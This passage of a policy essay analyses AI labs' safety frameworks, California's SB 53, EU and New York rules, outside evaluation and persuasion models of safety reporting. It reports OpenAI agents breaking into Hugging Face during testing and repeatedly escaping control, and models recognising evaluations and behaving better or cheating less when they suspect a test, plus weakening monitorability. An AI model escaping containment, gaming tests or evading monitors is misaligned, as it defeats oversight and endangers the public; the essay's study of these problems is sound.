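Labs also watch each other's frameworks. Anthropic writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind (with its Frontier Safety Framework) adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own. Anthropic had hoped for this "race to the top". The same influence could also weaken frameworks, since a lab that drops a promise makes it easier for others to drop theirs.

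### How free should a lab be to revise?

The best argument for letting labs revise their frameworks is that they wrote their first rules knowing very little. OpenAI called its 2023 thresholds "speculative". In its first policy, Anthropic compared the task to "building the airplane while flying it", because it had to write rules for systems nobody had built. A lab that could never replace an outdated test would end up reporting meaningless results.

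Rigid rules also encourage a lab to write vague requirements. Anthropic writes that it could have kept its old structure and defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet. This would have looked consistent, and readers would have found it harder to notice than an open rewrite.

But while ignorance is a good reason to replace a test that no longer measures anything, it does not explain why a lab should drop a promise not to deploy a model whose risks are too high, however the lab measures them. Anthropic's case for dropping such a promise depends on what competitors and governments do, and a lab can write those conditions into a promise beforehand, as OpenAI did with its clause on rivals. If a lab can withdraw a promise whenever keeping it becomes burdensome, readers mostly learn from it what the lab would have done anyway.

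Even so, a promise that a lab can revise has some value. It holds until the lab publicly withdraws it, which may embarrass the lab, and a safety team can cite it in arguments inside the company. Public goals may work similarly. By April 2, 2026, less than six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic reported that it had met two of its new goals by launching a set of ambitious security projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Readers can follow this progress, but Anthropic sets the goals, judges whether it has met them and can change them. It says only that it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal just because it cannot meet it.

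A notice period would help to separate revisions from results, but neither lab promises one. Anthropic undertakes to publish a new version "prior to or on its effective date", so a version can take effect the day it is published. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets no minimum notice. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. If 30 days' notice had been required, any looser rule that OpenAI proposed after the announcement would have taken effect too late for the launch, unless OpenAI delayed the release.

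Labs should still be able to tighten their rules immediately in an emergency, so the notice period would apply only to changes that loosen them. It isn't always clear whether a change tightens or loosens a rule. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", which could describe either. It would be simpler to judge each model by the version of the framework in force when its testing began, much as medical journals judge a trial by its registered design. The lab would then have to publish that date.

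Change logs take less work, and both companies keep them, but their quality varies. Anthropic provides marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, which mostly made small changes. For version 3.0, the largest change, the log inside the policy has only two sentences and a link to the announcement. A more useful log would list each promise the lab removed or weakened, the old and new wording, and the lab's reason for the change. SB 53 achieves part of this by requiring labs to publish and justify changes to the frameworks it covers.

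Requiring outside approval for changes would bind a lab more tightly, if the outsiders had no stake in the launch and could refuse. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, which the board can reverse, and also appoints the group's members. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

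In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The trust must also approve any report in which Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing risks that other developers already create. Under version 3.0, however, Anthropic only has to consult the trust before rewriting the policy, including this approval requirement.

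## Law and outside checks: who can make a lab keep to its framework

Anthropic can change its own rule on outside approval, but not a statute. California was the first US state to pass a law specifically on the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its strictest duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

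### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of models used only internally. The law sets no thresholds or tests of its own. A framework that left every decision to executives' judgment would probably satisfy the requirement and would be easy to comply with. SB 53 therefore makes it riskier for a lab to depart from its announced policy, but the lab can still choose a lax policy.

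A large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A system card counts. The report must summarize the lab's assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps the lab took to follow the framework. The Midas Project's complaint about loss of control rests on this duty. But a lab whose framework calls for no assessment of a particular risk has nothing to summarize on that risk, and a lab that used no outside evaluators need only say so.

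The public gets no such report on a model a lab keeps in-house. Instead, the lab sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

A lab that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days after the change to publish the new version and a justification, but it doesn't have to give notice beforehand. It could loosen a rule on the morning of a launch, and people reading that day's system card might not see the new rule for a month. However, if the card said the model complied with the framework and left out the change, the lab would risk violating the law's separate ban on misleading statements.

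SB 53 lets labs redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could recover a redacted passage. But the law doesn't require labs to log their test runs, so there may be no record of the five failures before a published pass.

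### False statements and honest mistakes

SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models and how they manage it. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. If a lab promises to clear one unsafe model in ten, but clears all of them and writes in each card that it followed its framework, it breaks both the duty to comply and the ban on false statements.

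The first ban also partly covers the voluntary policies that labs keep alongside their legal frameworks. Anthropic would not violate SB 53 just by departing from its Responsible Scaling Policy, unless the policy were also part of its legal framework. But if Anthropic falsely claimed to have followed the policy, it would be making a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

The law exempts a lab's statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous, an honest and reasonable misreading could excuse what the lab wrote in its report, but not a failure to comply, because the exception covers only statements. To decide whether the lab had complied, a court would have to settle what the framework meant, and vague wording would make a violation harder to prove.

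### A fine of at most $1 million

A lab that violates these duties faces a civil penalty that depends on how serious the violation is. The act, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The law's strictest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

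In the earlier deterrence example, the lab could gain up to $100 million by cheating. A 20% chance of discovery, a $50 million fine and $250 million in lost business kept it to its policy for 60% of unsafe models, just above the 4/7 it needed. If the fine is $1 million, the expected penalty falls from $60 million to $50.2 million, and the lab keeps to its policy for about half of unsafe models. That is below 4/7, so a receiver that accepts either every cleared model or none rejects them all.

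The act doesn't define how to count violations, so a court might count many. It would take 50 maximum fines to restore the $50 million in the example. For a single violation, the fine matters much less than the law's effect on the other two numbers, the chance of discovery and the business a lab loses. An official finding that a lab broke its own safety rules could drive away customers and investors. Investors matter to Anthropic, which filed an amended registration statement for a share offering in November 2026.

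### Employees who report

Staff are most likely to know that a lab reran a test or relaxed a pass mark. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to silence or punish "covered employees" who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or that the lab has violated the act. So an employee can report a broken framework without having to show that the model is dangerous.

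Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who files one, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

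The act defines covered employees as only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who saw someone rerun a safety test would probably not qualify, though the act preserves other employees' protection under California's general whistleblower law. Neither the ban on retaliation nor the internal channel helps someone who wants to go to a newspaper.

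Even a small willingness to report can matter. If six employees know of a departure and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 26%. With a $1 million fine and $250 million in lost business, the lab's announcements can persuade the receiver if the chance of discovery is at least about 23%. In practice colleagues often stay silent together, which would lower the 26%. Reports to the Attorney General are also exempt from the public records law, so the lab loses business only if the state acts publicly or the story comes out another way.

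### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its models' July break-in at Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI gave the public misleading assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

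These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the impression they give. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

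The suit is California's most prominent case against an AI lab, and it resembles a case about a broken safety framework. But its caption cites only the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, and its opening paragraphs don't mention SB 53. The suit could still include a claim based on SB 53, because California courts let a plaintiff use the unfair competition law to sue over a breach of another law.

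The older laws have some advantages for the state. SB 53 obliges a lab to comply with its published framework, which may not include an internal policy on test environments. Under the unfair competition law, the state can challenge a statement that was likely to deceive the public without proving intent to deceive. That could matter because, according to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. If so, OpenAI might argue under SB 53 that it made its earlier assurances in good faith, and the state would answer that they were unreasonable because OpenAI had ignored or missed warning signs for weeks.

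The unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but courts can count a great many violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that the state wants monetary damages, but the caption lists civil penalties, which go to the government and do not compensate victims.

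Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices at issue. In the deterrence condition, the lab would then lose its gain whenever someone discovered the departure. This helps, but it is far from enough by itself when discovery is unlikely. At a 20% chance of discovery, a lab that stood to gain $50 million would still need to face another $200 million in fines and lost business to be deterred, compared with $250 million if it could keep the profit.

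The investigation also gives some evidence of how much an enforcer can see. The state served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's claim that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. According to the complaint, it did tell the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state's account is right, several weeks and a subpoena were not enough to get the full list of these incidents. The lawsuit may produce more, since a court can order a party to hand over evidence.

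Hugging Face noticed the break-in because it was the victim. If a lab had quietly lowered the pass mark on a safety test, no other company would have had reason to call. The case is therefore weak evidence that California could detect the kind of departure the persuasion models describe.

Other parties are using the law too. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that a coalition of 15 states was demanding answers about the July incident. Four days before California sued, four nonprofits filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The nonprofits argue that the companies "must be stopped" because the companies cannot control their systems. This demand goes well beyond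 making the companies follow their frameworks.

California also bargained with OpenAI directly when the company restructured in 2025. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says the state secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". A state can get such concessions only when a company needs something from it, and a promise to prioritize safety is even harder to check than a framework.

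### Who sees what in Europe and New York

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives the regulator more information than SB 53 does, but it gives the public less. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each covered model. They have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only if publication helps to assess or reduce the risk.

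Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act is closer to California's law, but it adds an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish annual reports.

| | California: SB 53 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
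| What the public sees | Framework and summaries of risk assessments, with redactions | Summaries, in some cases | Information about safety protocols, with redactions |
| What the government receives | Summaries on internal use; reports of critical incidents, usually within 15 days | Framework, model reports and reports of serious incidents | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Who can look further | The Attorney General, by subpoena | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test the model itself or through experts | The new office and the Attorney General |
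| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The power to test a model lets an inspector learn something about the state directly and depend less on the lab's message. Testing does not reveal whether the lab followed its own procedure. To find that out, the AI Office would have to demand the lab's records and know what to ask for.

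European fines also grow with a company's revenue. A lab with $10 billion in revenue could face a fine of $300 million. With the earlier example's 20% chance of discovery and $250 million in lost business, the expected penalty would be $110 million. That exceeds any gain the lab could make by cheating, so its announced policy would always bind. But if the AI Office never checked, the larger fine would deter no more than California's.

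### Nobody has to check

The most serious criticism of SB 53 is that it doesn't require systematic verification. The state reviews the incident reports it receives, but nobody has to compare a system card with the lab's records before or after a release. An earlier version of the bill would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement before passing the law. The law now relies on the lab's own reports, its employees, and an Attorney General who needs a reason before investigating. The law on drug trial results set similar duties and much larger fines, but it achieved little while nobody enforced it.

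The legislature's findings partly defend SB 53. Major labs already published frameworks voluntarily, but some reported too little or inconsistently, so lawmakers made reporting mandatory. They describe whistleblower protection and public information as "key instruments to increase transparency", and wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. They concede that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". On this view, SB 53 is a first step that gives outsiders a dated document to hold a lab to and gives the state grounds to sue.

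Another argument for waiting is that auditors have no settled standard for judging whether a model is safe. If the law required audits before such a standard existed, labs might buy certificates that meant little and use them to reassure the public.

That argument is stronger against certifying safety than against checking compliance. An auditor can find out whether a lab ran the tests in its framework, how many times it ran them and whether it published the results, all without knowing how dangerous the model is. The auditor wouldn't have to examine every release, either. Suppose an auditor checked a random 40% of releases and always recognized a departure. With $250 million in lost business and a $1 million fine, the expected penalty would be just over $100 million, enough to deter every departure in the example. But this works only if the findings become public, because nearly all of the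 penalty is lost business.

### What outside evaluators are allowed to see

Outside evaluators already test some models before release, usually for dangerous abilities. A compliance audit would instead check whether the lab followed its policy. SB 53 mentions only the first kind of check. It requires a large developer to describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, but doesn't require it to hire any. The EU's code does expect signatories to use independent outside evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

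METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 shows how such arrangements can divide control. METR used its own tests, which measured the length of the software tasks the model could complete. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and gave it background information about the model's training. In return for this sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal teams required the right to review and approve METR's public report, a condition METR disclosed. Readers could therefore have some confidence in the choice of tests, but they had to trust that OpenAI's right of approval had not affected what METR published.

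Control over publication can matter more than the quality of the test. Suppose an outside test passes every safe model and one unsafe model in five. If one evaluator tests all 1,000 models in the running example and publishes every result, 440 models pass, and each is 68% likely to be safe. Now suppose the lab hires three evaluators who make independent errors, and publishes one pass if it gets any. About 642 models then have a published pass, and each is 47% likely to be safe. If all three evaluators publish their results, a receiver can require three passes, and a model that gets them is about 98% likely to be safe. Real evaluators often use similar methods and miss the same problems, so the gain from requiring three passes would be smaller.

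If a lab picks the tests after trying them in private, an honest evaluator can end up confirming a result that the lab already knew would be favorable. The evaluator should therefore be able to add tests without telling the lab in advance. It also needs access to the version of the model that the lab will release, because testing an earlier version, or one with different safeguards, may not reveal much about the product.

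An auditor's honesty also depends on who pays. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories then cut pollution. Pollution is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, so an AI evaluator has more room to bias a judgment toward what the client wants.

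Anthropic's current policy addresses some of these problems. When Anthropic commissions an outside review of a risk report, the reviewers see a version with few or no redactions and review it publicly. They learn more than an ordinary reader, but they start from a document that Anthropic wrote, so they could miss a test that Anthropic left out. The trust's power to approve reviewers at least makes it harder for management to choose friendly ones.

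### Evaluators inside the lab

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would go much further. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. Stationing evaluators inside the labs bears most directly on undetectable deviations, because they could discover things that an evaluator who receives only the finished model could not. An evaluator who works in the building and can read the test logs could see that a lab had run a test six times before it passed, or that executives had changed a threshold after seeing the results.

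To hold a lab to its framework, evaluators would have to see every run, including runs on versions the lab abandoned, and be free to report to a regulator without the lab's approval. They would also need a precise framework to check against, because an evaluator can establish that a lab ran a test six times, but not that its "holistic judgment" was wrong.

Labs have good reasons to worry about outside inspections. Each additional person with access to model weights or security plans could leak them, and few people have the skills to evaluate advanced models. But much of the compliance work requires only logs and internal messages, so most inspectors would not need access to the weights.

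Inspectors who spend years inside one company may come to share its outlook. US regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, and a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Rotating evaluators between labs would reduce this risk. So would having a second team recheck a random sample of their work, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

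## Where the persuasion models fit safety pledges and where they do not

An inspector inside a lab can check whether the lab followed its own reporting rules and whether it added the safeguards it promised. The persuasion models cover only the reporting. Economists built them around prosecutors, schools and central banks, and nobody seems to have published one about AI labs' safety frameworks. The examples with 1,000 AI models adapt the economists' results to AI labs, so their value depends on how well the original assumptions hold there.

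The closest published work is about relationships other than the one between a lab and the audience for its safety pledges. *Roadmap on Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment and Governance in Sociotechnical Systems* (2024) suggests using persuasion to steer AI systems, with humans as the senders and the systems as the receivers. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), the senders are chatbot designers, who can train a system to sound more trustworthy than it is. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to study the release of AI models that could help both attackers and defenders find software flaws, but it does not study whether anyone should believe the developer's reports.

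### Promises to act

As *The Oracle's Gambit* points out, labs' frameworks are mostly about whether to deploy a model at all, which is a decision rather than a message. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it also said it had isolated Astra and similar models more strictly, encrypted their checkpoints (copies saved during training), monitored everything they did inside the company, and made internal use conditional on an alignment evaluation.

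Outsiders can check some of a lab's promises directly. If a lab pledges to delay a launch and then launches on the original date, nobody has to interpret a report to know it broke the pledge. Discovery is almost certain, so all that matters is whether the penalty exceeds the gain.

Monitoring is different because outsiders have to rely on the lab's word that it is running. OpenAI writes that the monitoring it added to Astra's public deployment uses significant computing power. A lab that quietly switched off such a system would save that computing power, and its product would look the same. The persuasion models therefore apply again, except that the lab is now reporting on something it chose itself.

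### When the reporting rule changes the safety work

In the running example, 30% of models are safe whatever the lab announces. *Bayesian Persuasion and Moral Hazard* (Boleslavsky and Kim, 2018) lets this share depend on a third player's hidden effort. In the paper's example, a school sets a grading policy, a student decides whether to work, and an employer sees only the grade. This example is easy to adapt because it uses the same numbers as the running example.

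Suppose that a model has a 30% chance of being safe if the lab's engineers do the safety work and no chance if they skip it. The receiver can't see whether they did it. An acceptance is worth 1 to the engineers, and the effort of doing the work reduces their payoff by 0.2. If the lab clears every safe model and 3/7 of the unsafe ones, engineers who do the work win acceptance 60% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.4. Engineers who skip it win acceptance 43% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.43. So they skip it, and a receiver who expects this rejects every model.

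The work is worthwhile only if the lab clears at most one third of its unsafe models. At that limit, the lab gets 533 models accepted instead of 600, and a cleared model has a 56% chance of being safe. The receiver decides correctly on 767 models instead of 700. The next table extends the example to other costs.

| Cost of safety work, relative to the value of an acceptance | Share of unsafe models the lab can clear | Models accepted | Chance that a cleared model is safe |
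|---|---|---|---|
| 17% or less | 43% | 600 | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 533 | 56% |
| 25% | 17% | 417 | 72% |
| 30% | 0% | 300 | 100% |
| More than 30% | – | 0 | – |

Weak commitment also does more damage here. At a cost of 20%, the lab needs χ to be at least 2/3, compared with 4/7 in the original example, because a lab that is free to ignore its policy clears every unsafe model, and the total share of unsafe models cleared can be at most one third. If χ is lower, the engineers stop doing safety work. A lab that nobody believes therefore has no safe models, compared with 300 in the original example.

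An inspector who checked only a lab's safety spending could make the lab's verdicts less informative. If the receiver could see that the engineers had done the safety work, the engineers would do it under any policy that led to enough acceptances, and the lab could go back to clearing 3/7 of its unsafe models. The receiver would be right 700 times instead of 767. Boleslavsky and Kim also construct a case in which making effort visible reduces both the effort and the information in the reports.

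Labs also delegate testing. *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion* (Youmbi Fotso and Chen, 2026) studies a principal that pays an intermediary according to the outcome, while the intermediary privately chooses the test. The principal can get its preferred test only if the two parties' payoffs are suitably aligned. Even if managers sincerely intend to follow their framework, a team whose rewards depend on launches may choose a different test from the one the managers want.

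### Tests that a model can recognize

A lab has to infer from tests whether its model is safe. The theory allows for this, since a disclosure policy can be a set of tests. But Kamenica and Gentzkow let the sender pick any test, and a lab has only the tests that exist. Suppose 30% of models are safe, and the lab's best test passes every safe model and half of the unsafe ones. A model that passes is then 46% likely to be safe. If a receiver requires a 50% chance of safety, no announcement will persuade it, however firmly the announcement binds the lab. The commitment payoff is therefore an upper limit, and a lab with poor tests may fall well short of it.

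Tests can also go wrong because someone tampers with their inputs. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) uses the example of "defeat devices", software that lowers a car's emissions only during testing. In the paper's model, a regulator publishes a test, and a manufacturer can secretly make a product look better than it is, at a cost that rises with the size of the deception.

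Suppose that product safety runs from −100 to 100, the regulator wants to approve everything from 0 upward, and each point of faking costs the maker 2% of the value of approval. If the pass mark is 0, makers of products between −50 and 0 will fake their way to approval. If the pass mark is 50, faking a pass costs more than approval is worth for products below 0, but is still worthwhile for products between 0 and 50. The regulator then approves exactly the products it wants, although many pass only because their makers faked the results. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and prove that the best tests rely on it.

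If faking each point costs only two thirds of 1% of the value of approval, even a pass mark of 100 won't prevent cheating, because the maker of a product at −20 could reach it for 80% of that value. The regulator does best to approve such a product one time in five without any faking, which leaves its maker no reason to cheat. If faking costs nothing, the test is useless unless the regulator can detect the faking and mark the result down.

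An AI model that behaves better when it recognizes a test resembles a car with a defeat device, even if nobody at the lab intended it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

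A model may raise the possibility that it is being tested and still behave normally. Some evidence suggests an effect on behavior, but the evidence is mixed. In peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blogger gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened by saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version. The blogger spent a few days on this single task and calls the work tentative.

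By contrast, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

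Suppose a lab's test should pass every safe model and one unsafe model in ten. If half of the 630 unsafe models that should fail recognize the test and behave well, the lab clears 385 unsafe models, and a cleared model is 44% likely to be safe instead of 81%. If instead a third of the safe models misread the test and fail it, a cleared model is 74% likely to be safe, and the lab wrongly holds back 100 safe models. In both cases the lab follows its policy every time, so χ is 1, a compliance audit would find nothing wrong, and fines would not help.

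Readers could correct for the bias if they knew its direction and size. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But the system card gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior.

In Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, detection is the remedy when faking is easy. With AI systems, detection is getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as how far monitors can catch a particular AI system. The underlying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that support monitorability are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

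*Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies a principal who keeps testing an agent who may be good or bad, where the bad type can pay to imitate the good one. The need to deter imitation limits how intensively the principal can test. A lab also has sources of evidence other than fixed tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short.

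### Readers who don't agree

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor and judge share a prior belief of 30%, but people who read system cards have no common prior. If a lab clears 3/7 of its unsafe models, a reader who started out 30% confident that a model was safe ends up at exactly 50%, while one who started at 20% reaches only 37% and one who started at 50% reaches 70%. To persuade the reader who started at 20%, the lab could clear at most a quarter of its unsafe models, and χ would have to be at least 0.75.

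The framework itself can change these beliefs. In the standard models, the sender knows no more than the receiver when it announces its policy. But a lab that revises its framework often knows something about its next model that outsiders don't, so they may take an unusually loose rule as a sign that the model is dangerous, even before anyone has tested it.

Readers can judge a report without knowing χ exactly. Suppose a reader thinks χ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.9. When judging a single report, this reader should use the average, 0.65, because the number of unsafe models the reader expects the lab to have cleared depends only on that average. Since 0.65 is above 4/7, a strict enough policy still works. But readers with different averages will react differently to the same card, and the lab has to guess those averages.

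The audiences also have different stakes. Suppose that customers accept a model if it is at least 50% likely to be safe, a regulator requires 75%, and both read the same card. The lab can clear 600 models and satisfy only the customers, or clear 400 and satisfy both. It chooses the stricter policy if the regulator's approval is worth more than half as much as the customers'. The customers then benefit from the regulator's caution, since the lab clears 100 unsafe models instead of 300. If the lab could report to each audience separately, it would give the customers the laxer report.

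Attackers read public reports too. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) contains an example in which an AI system knows how strong a defender is and can reveal it. Revealing strength deters an attack, but if the system reveals only strength, an attacker can infer weakness from its silence. The defender would be better off if the system could commit to revealing nothing. A lab that published its security results only when they were good would create the same problem.

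Most people who would suffer in a catastrophe are not receivers in the models' sense, because they never accept or reject anything. SB 53 doesn't require a lab to get approval before a launch, either. In the theory, a rational receiver never loses by reading reports, because it could always ignore them, but this conclusion does not extend to these bystanders. In the running example, customers who distrust the lab reject everything. If its policy becomes credible, they accept 600 models, including 300 unsafe ones. The customers are no worse off on average, but bystanders face 300 unsafe models instead of none. More commitment power helps bystanders only if the policy is strict enough for them.

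### Words instead of probabilities

The sender in a persuasion model announces a set of probabilities, so its promise is unambiguous. Labs write their frameworks in ordinary language and leave room for judgment, so what they promised can be disputed. For example, OpenAI and its critics still disagree about whether the company's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Suppose a lab's framework can mean either "never clear an unsafe model" or "clear up to 60% of them", and the lab clears 420 of its 700 unsafe models. On the lax reading, the lab has kept its word every time, so χ is 1. On the strict reading, it followed its policy for 40% of unsafe models. The lab's conduct doesn't show which description is right.

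The choice of interpretation doesn't affect whether a reader should accept a model, because a cleared model is 42% likely to be safe under either one and the reader should reject it. It matters a great deal to a court, though, because the lab has broken a promise under only one of them. The persuasion models' conclusions about what readers should do therefore still hold when the wording is vague, provided readers expect the lab to use the most convenient interpretation. But the conclusions about penalties no longer hold, because a penalty for departing from the policy deters nobody if the lab can defend every departure as compliance.

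### Labs that mind the risk

Lipnowski and colleagues derive their graph method for a sender that cares only about what the receiver does. People who run AI labs presumably also care whether their models hurt anyone. If this concern is the same for every model, it changes nothing in the running example unless it outweighs the gain from acceptance. A lab that discounts the acceptance of an unsafe model by half still wants that acceptance, so it chooses the same policy and needs the same χ. If the concern outweighed the gain, the lab would report truthfully without any rule.

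The lab's concern about releasing an unsafe model more plausibly varies from model to model. Suppose the lab would rather hold back 60% of its 700 unsafe models than release them. With no commitment at all, it clears the 300 safe models and the remaining 280 unsafe ones. A cleared model is then 52% likely to be safe, which is enough for the receiver to accept it. So a conscientious enough lab may avoid the collapse that the theory predicts for a lab with no commitment power.

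But readers can't observe how much a lab cares about safety, and a lab that cared very little would gain by claiming to care more. Concern about safety can also lead a lab to want its own risky model accepted, if it thinks its rivals are more careless and the world is safer if it stays ahead.

### Whether to use the models at all

The exact thresholds should not be trusted much, because they vary widely with what we assume about readers. If readers think 40% of models are safe and accept a model once they think it is at least 50% likely to be safe, a lab needs a χ of only 1/3 to persuade them. If they think 20% are safe and require 95%, it needs about 0.99. Nobody knows where real labs and readers fall in that range.

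The best reason for using the persuasion models anyway is that they show which facts about a pledge matter, and in which direction, without requiring precise numbers. Throughout that range, more worried readers need a rule that binds more firmly. A lab's record on unsafe AI models also matters far more than its record on safe ones, so an investigator with limited time should start with the AI models that came closest to failing. Common sense might have suggested both points, but the persuasion models also show how longer reports and stricter-sounding frameworks can fail to be more informative, which common sense would miss.

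The best reason not to apply persuasion models to safety pledges is that the models are about reporting, while the problem is mainly one of conduct. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, so an accurate system card at launch would have come too late to prevent it. A lab that truthfully announced that its model was dangerous and released it anyway would have a χ of 1. The most important promise Anthropic withdrew was to pause, not to publish. If regulators concentrated on whether system cards matched test logs, they could certify that a lab had described its risks accurately while it continued to take them.

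This objection holds for harm that occurs before a report exists, and for receivers who have no power to refuse a model. It is weaker for the central promises of most frameworks, because these depend on test results. A lab that has promised to stop if a model crosses a threshold can instead report that the model did not cross it, which is easier than stopping and harder to detect than openly breaking the promise. Karnofsky described pressure of this kind at Anthropic. Unless outsiders can rely on the report, they can't tell whether the lab was obliged to stop.
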